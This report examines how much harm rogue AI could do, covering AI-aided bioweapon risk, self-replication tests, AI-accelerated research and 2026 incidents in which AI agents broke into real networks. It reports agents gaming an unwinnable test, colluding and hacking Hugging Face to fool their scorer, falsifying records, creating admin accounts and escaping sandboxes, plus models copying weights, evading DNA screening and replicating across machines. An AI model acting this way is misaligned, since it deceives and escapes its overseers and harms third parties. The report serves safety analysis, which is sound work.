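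### AI-designed genomes

AI can also help design organisms directly. Researchers trained a model on DNA, roughly the way companies train chatbots on text, and used it to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They released the work in September 2025, and the journal Science published it in 2026. Tom's Hardware's *AI creates 16 new viruses that never existed in nature* reports that the model was trained on 9 trillion units of DNA.

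Wong and Tee (2026), in *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace*, say that the scientists crossed an important line. The pseudonymous blogger eukaryote (2026), in *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?*, is less impressed, arguing that the model mostly produced variations on something it had already seen. The blogger compares the method to training a language model on many copies of a famous poem, giving it the opening line and then announcing that it can write poetry. The blogger would still like the research to stop.

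The experiment shows that an AI can write a working genome for a very simple virus, but it provides little evidence about whether an AI could design a virus that spreads well between people. Researchers can make and test large numbers of bacterial viruses cheaply, so they can succeed even if many designs fail. An attacker could not be certain how a new virus spreads among people without infecting people. Even a very intelligent AI would face this obstacle, unless its predictions became good enough to make testing unnecessary.

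Design tools usually need an expert to run them, but that may be changing. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026), another RAND study, tested whether seven general-purpose models could choose and operate specialised biological software. The models could often do the early steps, but most could not do them consistently. The developers' safeguards also blocked many of the riskier requests. *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. What could go wrong?* (Pappas) raises the concern that research of this kind is moving faster than the rules that govern it.

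### Novices in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial of AI help in a real laboratory, held in the summer of 2025. In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together resembled the work of producing a virus, with a harmless virus as a stand-in. A randomly chosen half could use the internet and leading AI models with the safety filters turned off. The rest had only the internet, and neither group had a teacher.

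Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (69% compared with 55%), although this difference could be due to chance. The AI group also got further through almost every stage of the work. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6. Both groups said YouTube was more useful than any single AI model.

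So few people finished the core tasks that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing them. Forecasters had expected 27% of the AI group and 12% of the others to succeed, so they overestimated both how well novices would do and how much the AI would help.

The trial also left out large parts of a real attack. The organisers provided the laboratory and materials, and participants did each task separately. Small gains could compound over a longer project. Suppose there are five stages, each with a 10% chance of success, and AI makes success at each one 1.4 times as likely. The chance of completing all five rises more than fivefold, but only from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 19,000. If the attacker cannot do one of the stages at all, even with AI, the chance remains zero. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* similarly says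 that working out what the trial means for biosecurity requires judgements about many things it did not test.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back to the participants' notebooks and AI conversations and found another explanation, flawed planning, for a result that some people had taken as proof that hands-on skill is the main barrier. One task began with a planning problem that participants could solve entirely at a computer. Of the 60 people in the AI group who got as far as requesting materials, 31 ended up following a plan that could not have worked. The models had often given them bad advice. Of the 29 people with a workable plan, 12 (41%) then succeeded at the laboratory work.

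That rate may overstate how well the rest of the group would do, since people who planned well were probably better at the practical work too. But Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and handle badly written questions better. A repeat of the trial would therefore probably find a larger effect. It would be slow and expensive, since the original took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million, according to METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI systems. By the time the results came out, newer models had replaced most of those in the trial.

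Tests done entirely on computers are faster and show larger gains. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and sometimes beat experts. The study had 57 participants, but only ten worked on the multiple-choice and written questions. A critical review, *Novice Uplift?*, points out that accuracy rose from 5% to 17%, so novices with AI were still wrong about five times out of six.

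Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), scientists at SecureBio, argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that laboratory skill was never much of a barrier. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision, or weeks without it. Learning to diagnose unfamiliar failures takes years, but they think an attacker might not need that skill. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical sciences in 2022 alone, so many people already have the basic skills.

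Would-be attackers' inexperience is a poor safeguard. Still, deliberate epidemics are strikingly rare given how many people have the relevant skills. One likely reason is that the whole project is much harder than its separate steps, as Aum Shinrikyo's failure with biological weapons suggests. The other is that hardly anyone wants to start an epidemic. AI advice does not change that, but an AI system with harmful aims of its own might.

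### An attacker without hands

These trials all measured how much AI helps a person, and the known cases of misuse also involve people. In September 2026 Anthropic reported five cases in which scientists had used its Claude models for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons (Gounder 2026, *Anthropic report*). CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reports that the company blocked the scientists. These users were trained scientists, whereas most of the trials studied beginners.

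Unlike a novice, a rogue AI might have all the knowledge it needed to make a biological weapon, but it would have no hands, laboratory or suppliers.

A rogue AI that needed people to do physical work could try to pay or deceive them, so it would not need a human conspirator who shared its aims. Many people already take instructions from employers they have never met, and commercial laboratories run experiments for distant clients. None of them would need to know that they were working for an AI. AI systems have already tried to trick people during tests.

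But every person or company involved might notice that something was wrong. Suppose an attempt needs ten of them, and each has a 20% chance of becoming suspicious and reporting it. The chance that nobody reports it is about 11%. That is decent protection against one attempt, but over 20 independent attempts there is about a 90% chance that at least one goes unreported. In practice the attempts would not be independent, because investigators would learn from each one they caught. With an endemic level of rogue AI, this protection would depend on how quickly investigators learned and warned everyone else.

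Automation could reduce the number of people involved. OpenAI's safety documentation, as Turner quotes it, describes a simulation in which GPT-6.2 Astra had to plan and carry out several weeks of laboratory work on harmless organisms without further guidance, including operating the instruments, handling samples and recovering from mistakes. The simulation assumed an advanced and well-equipped facility, and OpenAI has not yet decided what result would be worrying. Real automated laboratories still need people to load, clean and repair the machines, and their owners can see what the machines are doing. For now, a rogue AI would therefore probably find a biological attack much harder than breaking into computers.

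This ceiling depends on what robots can do and how careful suppliers are, so it could rise quickly. The AI's aims might matter too. An AI cannot fall ill, so it would not be deterred from releasing a contagious disease by the risk of infection, as a person might be by the risk to himself and his family. But an AI that depends on people to run power stations and make computer chips has a strong reason to keep them alive, at least until machines can replace them.

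### How much defences would help

Screening DNA orders can prevent some attacks, but it doesn't lower the harm ceiling. Companies that make DNA for researchers can check whether an order resembles part of a dangerous organism and whether the customer has a legitimate reason to order it. Gounder describes gaps in this screening and in US government rules on risky research, and stresses that Anthropic blocked the five cases voluntarily. AI may also weaken the screening. In SecureBio's evaluations, a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards scored about 70% on a test of whether AI agents can evade commercial screening software. Every version with the full safeguards refused the task.

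A policy analysis described in ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) proposes nine layers of defence. It argues that governments may be able to stop a lone attacker by restricting information and materials, but mostly have to deter states. A rogue AI would need suppliers, as a lone attacker does, but it might have a state's expertise, and threats might not deter it. Defence would then depend mainly on restricting materials. MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* reports that opinion is divided on whether new measures are necessary, and that quite a few scientists think the existing ones are enough.

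Defences that act after an outbreak has begun can lower the harm ceiling, especially if they act quickly. If cases double every week, noticing the outbreak four weeks earlier means a sixteenth as many cases when the response begins. Hospitals can look for unusual illnesses, and laboratories can monitor sewage for unfamiliar pathogens.

Governments can stockpile protective equipment in advance because it works without anyone knowing much about the disease. It also doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose each case would normally infect three others. If masks, clean air and distancing together prevent 60% of infections, each case infects 1.2 others, and in a simple epidemic model the disease still reaches 31% of the population. If they prevent 70%, each case infects 0.9 others and the outbreak dies out. A small improvement that brings this figure below one can therefore save an enormous number of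 lives.

Vaccines are slower. The first COVID-19 vaccines reached the public a record 11 months or so after scientists published the virus's genome. AI may speed up vaccine design. *Researchers Are Using AI to Create Vaccines—and It's Working* (Cara, 2026) reports on the first human trial of a University of Cambridge vaccine that AI designed to work against many coronaviruses at once. The vaccine appeared to be safe and produced an immune response to several of them. The trial did not test whether it prevents disease, and a vaccine for one family of viruses would not protect against an attack with another.

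The best evidence of how much these defences would lower the worst case comes from COVID-19, when attempts to slow the disease reduced deaths by an estimated factor of as much as eight in some countries. Those countries had little equipment in reserve and began late, so better preparation could do more. People would also take greater care to avoid a deadlier disease. But nurses, lorry drivers and power-station engineers might stay at home too, and people would then start dying from shortages. Nobody has tested these defences against a disease that spreads as easily as COVID-19 and kills a large share of the people it infects.

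### The ceiling on one attack

The evidence gives no good reason to believe that the harm from a biological attack has a low ceiling. Natural epidemics have killed tens of millions of people, and a designed one could be worse. Biological attacks have been small so far because very few people have tried and success is difficult. These factors make a catastrophe less likely without limiting how large it could be.

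The number of attempted attacks a world could tolerate depends on how likely each one is to succeed. As a rough calculation, if a successful attack killed as many people as Cirillo and Taleb's average epidemic, a world that accepted 8,000 deaths a year could tolerate one successful attack every 875 years. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeded, it could tolerate slightly more than one attempt a year. If AI raised the success rate to one in 100, it could tolerate only one attempt about every nine years. Defences that cut deaths in every epidemic eightfold would roughly offset that increase, but they would have to work against whatever disease the attacker chose.

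Cutting off only the largest epidemics would help less. With a tail exponent of 0.62, lowering the ceiling from 8 billion deaths to 800 million reduces the average death toll by a bit more than half. The lower ceiling matters far more for irreversible harm, because a world that had lost a tenth of its people could eventually recover. Isolation and protective equipment may well be enough to keep the ceiling below extinction, even for a disease that no vaccine could stop in time.

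## Tests of AI self-replication and self-improvement

An endemic level of rogue AI is tolerable only while the number of rogue systems and the harm each one can do remain limited. Self-replication could increase the number of systems, and self-improvement could increase the harm each one can do. If the average harm per attack doubled every year, a society that can tolerate 100 attacks a year now could tolerate only 12 or 13 a year three years later. If attacks started at 100 a year and also doubled annually, it would by then face 800 a year.

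### METR's rogue replication model

In November 2024, METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* described how a large population of rogue AIs might arise. The scenario was speculative at the time because no model could carry out more than parts of it.

METR's scenario starts with a model getting loose, because a thief steals it, its developer publishes it or it copies itself out. The copies then need an income. METR's main example was email fraud against businesses, where a 5% share of what criminals already take would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The copies would spend this on computing power. Sellers' identity checks would be an obstacle, but METR thought the copies could probably get past basic checks or buy ordinary gaming hardware instead. More computing power would run more copies, which would earn money for still more computing power. The copies would spread over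 many hidden sites so that the police could not shut them all down in one raid.

METR looked for a decisive barrier at each stage and didn't find one. Modest obstacles still add up over several stages, as they do in making a biological weapon, but an AI system capable enough for the hardest stage would probably manage the others.

### RepliBench

The UK's AI Security Institute turned a similar list of stages into a set of tests in 2025. UK AISI's *RepliBench* covers four abilities that a system would need in order to replicate in the real world:

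- obtaining its own weights, the large file of numbers that makes up a trained model
- getting a copy to run on new computers
- acquiring money or computing power
- keeping its access to those computers and staying out of human control

The best model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the 20 task families, and in nine of the 20 when given the hardest versions. Allowing ten attempts is generous, because a model with only a 7% chance of success on each attempt would meet this threshold, and a real system might be caught after its first failure.

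Models were good at tasks with clear instructions and well-designed websites, such as renting computers. They had some success in persuading simulated people to give them money. They failed the identity check completely, and they struggled to get past realistic protections on model weights or to set up copies that would keep running. Some failures may have understated the models' ability, because models sometimes noticed they were in a simulation and refused to continue, or reported finishing tasks they never started.

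Black, Stickland and colleagues, who built the tests, concluded that the models were not yet a credible threat but were improving rapidly. A model that fails an essential task probably can't replicate, but one that passes every task separately might still fail to combine them.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* describes the evidence on replication as conflicting and reports a substantial gap between completing individual steps and completing the whole process. The paper was published in October 2026, but this assessment rests on RepliBench and one other study from 2025. Several teams have since tested the whole process.

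### Replication tests in 2026

In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) at Palisade Research gave models a single instruction to break into another computer and set up a working copy of an AI model there. They counted an attempt as a success if the new copy answered questions. The table leaves out attempts that the models refused.

| Model | Released | Working copies | Success rate |
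|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 2 of 36 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 6 of 37 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 29 of 36 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0 of 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0 of 85 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 12 of 36 | 33% |

These models had no access to their own weights, so they installed a copy of Qwen, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. Several Qwen models did copy themselves. The best of them, Qwen3.6-27B, succeeded in 33% of attempts and needs only one data-centre chip. In a separate run, it spread through a chain of four computers on three continents in 2 hours and 41 minutes, and no human intervened after the first instruction.

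The targets were easy, each with one simple weakness and no other defences. The researchers told the models which computer to attack, but the models had to find and exploit the weakness themselves. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory would be finding computers that are poorly protected and powerful enough to run the model. An expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* said the trajectory was the really new part, which seems right. The Claude and GPT models in the table are now several generations old.

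Cheap household devices are much easier to find. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman (2026) tested whether AI could spread through such devices. They first split a model with 26 billion parameters across 15 Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each. The model ran, but it produced only about one word every three seconds.

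Zhou and Freeman then planted a self-copying program in a simulated network of eight devices. GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight in four of five trials (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*). Smaller models completed individual steps but could not combine them. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if small models keep improving at their past rate.

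Gregory Kurtzer, who runs a software company, objected that the experiment was "engineered to succeed". The researchers used their own software to launch the program and told it to spread, and the target machines required no password. According to Wallstreetcn's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), GLM-5.2 was also installing a much smaller model than itself, so its success doesn't show that the copies could have continued without it. Kurtzer's points are good reasons not to expect an outbreak next month, but weaker reasons not to expect one later, because many real devices also have poor security and a criminal could supply the instruction to spread.

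A worm that a criminal releases and can no longer recall would count as rogue AI even though a person started it. It is less clear whether a model would start one by itself. Air and colleagues report that the AI Security Institute had seen no spontaneous attempts by the end of 2025, although its measure of replication ability had risen from 5% to 60% in two years. Other researchers have provoked attempts. In one experiment, Claude 3 Opus tried to copy its weights out in 35% to 80% of trials after training on documents which implied that its developer would retrain it to obey harmful requests, compared with 0.5% without that training.

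### How fast defenders would have to work

If a copy makes n attempts to replicate before somebody removes it, and each attempt has a chance p of success, it leaves n × p new copies on average. As with a disease, the population grows if that number is more than 1. A copy would need about 17 attempts to replace itself at Claude Opus 4's 6% success rate, and one or two at Claude Opus 4.6's 81%. Replication took 30 to 60 minutes in the Palisade tests, while Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to notice an intruder. That is enough time for at least 240 attempts, so even the weakest models that succeeded would have time to multiply if they could find enough easy targets.

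Spreading through household devices would be slower. The Chinese technology site Huxiu reports that a model running on TV boxes would need 71 to 150 hours to set up one new copy, which fits Zhou and Freeman's estimate that the population would double every few days. If the population doubles every three days without interference, and defenders remove half of all copies within ten days, it still doubles about every 4.3 days and grows from one copy to a million in under three months. Defenders would have to remove half of the copies within three days, the doubling time without interference, to stop the growth.

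Even without faster removal, the growth ends when the population runs short of vulnerable devices. In the simplest epidemic model, where a cleaned device can be infected again, the share of vulnerable devices that are infected settles at

1 − (doubling time / median time to removal)

If a copy takes three days to spread to another device and defenders take ten days to remove it, the infected share of devices settles at 70%. Cutting removal to four days lowers the share to 25%, and at three days the population dies out. Replicating AI can therefore settle at a steady level, but that level could be very high, and small changes in how fast defenders work can shift it a lot. It falls further if defenders also protect each device they clean from reinfection.

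A large population of this kind might still do little harm. A real botnet, a network of hijacked devices, once contained more than 2 million TV boxes, routers and similar machines. Wallstreetcn reports Zhou and Freeman's estimate that the same number of devices running AI would have as much computing power as about 40 H100s, the Nvidia chips that many AI companies use. Anybody could rent that much computing power for roughly $100 to $160 an hour at the prices Air and colleagues give. Criminals already use botnets to overwhelm websites with traffic, so the AI might add little except that it would be harder to remove.

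### What an income of $300 million would buy

Money would give a rogue population far more computing power than television boxes. Suppose it earns $300 million a year by fraud, in line with METR's 2024 example, and spends all of it on renting GPUs, the chips that run AI models, at $2 an hour:

$300 million / (8,760 hours × $2) ≈ 17,000 GPUs running continuously

At the 2026 prices in the Palisade paper, the same income would be enough to rent about 8,600 to 13,700 H100s, or more than 17,000 of the older A100s.

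A leading laboratory has much more computing power than a population of AIs with 17,000 GPUs. In October 2025 Anthropic announced a deal for up to a million of Google's AI chips, with more than a gigawatt of capacity due in 2026. The chips are not identical to GPUs, but 17,000 is less than 2% of a million. If progress in AI were strictly proportional to computing power, the population would need almost 60 years to match one year of work by a laboratory with a million chips, so it could not win a race to build better models.

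A rogue AI with 17,000 GPUs could still do a great deal of harm with existing models. A copy of Qwen3.6-27B fits on one A100, so 17,000 GPUs could run at least 17,000 copies. Running around the clock, they would work as many hours as about 70,000 people working 40 hours a week. Fewer copies of a larger model would fit. Nolan reports that some leading models may have more than 5 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, a model of that size would fill the memory of about 63 H100s, so 17,000 chips could run only about 270 copies, although each could work on many tasks at once.

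The gap in computing power therefore limits self-improvement more than it limits ordinary attacks. The population's conspicuousness would probably limit its size sooner. It would be paying data centres about $34,000 an hour, and banks and cloud companies can refuse a suspicious customer more easily than the police can prevent every fraud. Hidden clusters of gaming hardware would be harder to find but also harder to expand. Governments could plausibly hold a rogue population to a small share of the world's computing power, but eliminating it would be much more difficult.

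None of this applies to a rogue system that is still running inside a laboratory and can use its chips. A population of rogue systems also doesn't have to steal everything it uses from strangers. Live Science mentions a December 2025 study, by scientists linked to the Chinese company Alibaba, in which an experimental agent broke out of its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission.

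### AI that speeds up AI research

Laboratories already use AI to build better AI. Humans still direct the work, so this is not yet full self-improvement, but it is the best available evidence on how quickly the harm ceiling could rise.

METR examined Anthropic for 11 weeks between August and October 2026. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on internal data and interviews, but before publication Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. The pace estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous pace depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks,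 and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models.

These figures come from tasks with clear answers, and progress on messier work may be slower. But they are better evidence than what existed earlier in the year. In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse and people are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up.

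Anthropic has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Roughly, the threshold is met when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that it already has. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold by then.

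The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, changed its mind because of METR's assessment. Its August report, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), had barely changed its forecasts. Three months later, the group calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. (If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling, the factor is 2^0.8, or about 1.7.) Even in the most aggressive version of the group's August model, the chance of a speedup that large by November was less than 4%.

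They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The dates vary with the method:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Their full model, adjusted to match the 1.7 figure | February 2027 |
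| Recent progress continues in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in how much of Anthropic's research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Trend in staff reports of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |

These methods are not independent because most of them rely on data from the same company. When a measurement is this far from a model's prediction, the measurement could also be wrong. Given the range of 1.1 to 2.9, the true effect might be modest. Still, even the slowest method puts the date less than two years away, which is a short time for a government to rely on a ceiling set by what AI can do today.

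### Whether computing power is a bottleneck

Researchers need chips to run their experiments. If AI supplies a million researchers but the number of chips stays the same, most of those researchers may have to wait for a turn. People who expect this bottleneck think it will keep AI research from speeding up very much. Others think that better researchers will get more research out of the same chips by choosing more informative experiments, running them on smaller models and writing more efficient code.

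A reader of an essay by METR researcher Kwa gives a simple version of the bottleneck argument for programming. If half of a team's time is spent on work other than coding, and nothing can replace that work, even instantaneous coding would at most double the team's output.

Economists describe how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. An elasticity of zero means that extra researchers are useless without extra chips. Above 1, enough researchers can make up for any shortage of chips. If the two start out equally important and the number of chips is fixed, then for σ below 1 the most that unlimited research labour can multiply output by is

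2^(σ / (1 − σ))

This is 2 when σ is 0.5 and 16 when σ is 0.8. As σ approaches 1, the limit disappears.

The data haven't settled which value of σ is right. In 2025 Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated it from the records of four AI companies between 2014 and 2024. Their basic model gave about 2.6, which would mean no bottleneck. When they accounted for experiments on the most advanced models needing more computing power as those models grow, they got roughly zero, which would mean a complete bottleneck.

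More recent evidence from METR supports those who doubt the compute bottleneck. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the acceleration at Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses METR's finding of no visible bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns. That finding is hard to reconcile with an elasticity of zero, unless chips were not scarce to begin with.

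But an acceleration of 1.7 times doesn't rule out a limit of 2. If σ is 0.5 in the formula, research labour would have to increase almost sixfold to produce an acceleration of 1.7 times, and no further increase could raise it above 2. Progress would look impressive until shortly before it reached the limit. The acceleration is still growing, which is some evidence against such a limit, and the next year or so should be much more informative than the data up to 2024.

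The harm ceiling would rise even if there were a low limit on how much AI could speed up its own progress. At twice the old pace, AI would improve as much in one year as it used to in two. A limit would mainly rule out the more extreme scenario, in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it before governments can react.

### Better models without self-improvement

A rogue AI population could improve without doing any research. Whenever a company published a stronger open-weight model, the population could download it and switch to it.

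Open models now gain capabilities soon after closed ones. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish, and gave it only to selected defenders. About five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 was also strong at this. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests.

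Fasano and colleagues work at Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but others have also found the model unusually capable. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), the security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model. GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading closed models, so five months probably underestimates the full gap. The gap to the true frontier is even longer because companies also have stronger models that they have not released.

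A delay of this kind keeps the population behind the best closed models but doesn't stop it from improving. Air and colleagues cite a METR estimate that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete doubles about every four months. If open models follow the same trend five months behind, a population using them could handle tasks about 40% as long as the best closed models could. A year later, newer open models could let it handle tasks eight times as long, even if it had done nothing to improve itself.

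An AI system trying to preserve its own goals might avoid replacing itself with a different model, because the new model may not share those goals. This reason would not apply to a system that is only trying to finish a task, or to a worm whose instructions pass from one model to the next. In the Palisade tests, Claude and GPT models installed Qwen because the researchers had told them to. Some agents also downloaded the weights from a public website instead of copying them from the first computer, although nobody had suggested doing so.

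Populations can also learn a little without changing models. When small models in Zhou and Freeman's experiments left notes for later copies, their success rate at setting up a new copy rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) found that small language models can evolve through mutation and selection, but that it is not yet technically or economically feasible for a large one to teach a successor from scratch. Selection also favoured fewer mutations, and a model can stop evolving by reducing its own mutations to zero.

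Downloading the next open model is much easier than any of this, so it is probably the main way a rogue population would become more dangerous over the next few years. Governments could prevent this only by stopping developers from publishing stronger models, because nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have already downloaded.

### The gap between attackers and defenders

Defenders get better models too. If attackers and defenders improve at the same rate, the harm from each attack might stay about the same, however capable the attackers become. On this view, harm depends on the gap between them, and defenders who can use the newest closed models have a head start over a population of rogue AIs that relies on open ones.

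As with replacing weak cryptography, the head start helps defenders only if they finish in time. During the five months before GLM-5.3, the organisations with early access to Claude Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 weaknesses in important software. Somebody then has to write a repair for each weakness, and every user has to install it, which owners of cheap TV boxes may never do. A company that makes and installs its repairs within three months is safe before an equally capable open model arrives, but one that takes a year is exposed for seven months. By then, a new generation of models will have exposed more weaknesses.

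Faster AI research would give defenders with early access a larger advantage. If progress doubled in speed and the delay stayed at five months, their lead would represent twice as much progress. Faster research would help much less where defence depends on slow physical work, such as making electrical transformers or vaccines. In those cases, more capable attackers could raise the harm ceiling before defenders, though also more capable, could lower it.

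The head start also disappears if the rogue system is one of the newest closed models. Its developer would have nothing more capable to use against it, and might be relying on other copies of the same model to watch it. The relevant gap is then between the model and the people and weaker models supervising it, and faster progress widens that gap.

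## Reports on AI systems that broke into real networks in 2026

In July 2026 hundreds of AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test that should have kept them off the internet. The break-in did little harm, but possibly for reasons that will not last. OpenAI did not connect the break-in with its test until a week after it ended. *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (IANS, 2026) reports that in October the company still considered this the most severe case it had found.

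### The attack on Hugging Face

Two researchers at METR and one at Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, wrote the fullest account. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs the attack from the agents' messages and recorded reasoning.

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym. Each had to break into a practice program through one specified flaw and bring back a hidden code as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone. Many were unintentionally given impossible tasks. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the practice programs cannot be broken into through the specified flaw.

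Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. On 8 July one left a message where others could find it, and within a few hours more than 50 had joined in. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. They shared tools, gave each other assignments and agreed on ways to avoid interfering with each other's work, although these agreements sometimes broke down.

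They soon worked out how to produce the correct code for any task. But they expected the automated scorer to read the record of their work and fail any of them that had obtained the code improperly, so they spent the next few days trying to fool it. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Their reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. The attack was also unnecessary, because OpenAI had apparently never set up the check they were trying to beat.

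Hugging Face reached a different conclusion about the motive. Its timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), describes the intrusion as an attempt to steal the test's solutions. Hugging Face was working from traces of what the agents did, whereas Wijk and colleagues could read their reasoning, so the explanation about the scorer is probably right. It is also more worrying, because an agent that wants to fool its examiner has a reason to tamper with anything that records its behaviour, while one that only wants an answer can stop once it has it. About 7% of the transcripts contained false records of what an agent had done, though all the false records the investigators found were small trials.

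The investigators had unusually good access. They spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' original reasoning, covering just over 90% of the activity on the message board. But OpenAI chose the dates they could examine and could remove confidential details from their report. It had also shut down the main model involved, so they could not run experiments on it. The investigators took no payment, though they accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000.

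The transcripts were too many and too long for three people to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. That model also powered about 5% of the attacking agents, and they say they cannot rule out that it misled them. Their agreement with OpenAI did not cover how far the attacking agents had compromised either company's systems. It also did not cover whether those agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, which is the most important question for estimating a harm ceiling.

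### The damage

OpenAI wrote in its technical report that agents ran commands on 41 of the workers that process Hugging Face's datasets, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. The agents went from a single worker to administrator access across several clusters of machines in under 13 hours. Hugging Face said the only customer content they accessed was five datasets that seem to be connected to cybersecurity tests.

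Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets. By 16 July, three days after the last significant intrusion, the company had rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the affected credentials, but it was still checking whether the agents had reached other data. AI helped the company reconstruct the attack in hours instead of days. The commercial models it tried first refused to analyse the attackers' commands, so it ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own computers.

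OpenAI may have suffered more damage than the victim of the attack. Its agents had already knocked out one of its internal services on 4 July, and by 19 July they had gained administrator control of one of its cloud clusters. The company had to rebuild the cluster, remove 22 administrator accounts that models had created, and stop all work with the research model that carried out most of the attack.

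OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found three incidents involving six runs, or about one run in 23,500. In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, that the first review had missed. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. All four incidents happened in tests supplied by the security firm Irregular. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left them connected.

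| Attackers | Systems entered | Data taken or damage done | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 700 OpenAI agents | Hugging Face, including 41 dataset workers and at least one whole machine | Credentials, four private code repositories, five customer datasets | Machines rebuilt within three days |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | One company | Credentials and user data taken, some records deleted | No figure given |
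| Claude Mythos 5 | 15 systems that installed its malicious software, and one security firm's database | One firm's credentials | Software taken down after about an hour; no figure for the firm |
| Anthropic research model | One company's web application | No figure given | No figure given |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Outside systems, number not given | No figure given | No figure given |

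Neither Hugging Face's disclosure nor Anthropic's July report estimates the cost of the damage. Nothing in them suggests a loss anywhere near the $800 million minimum for Johansmeyer's list of cyber catastrophes. The 15 systems that installed Mythos 5's software probably all belonged to security companies, which install suspicious programs to examine them.

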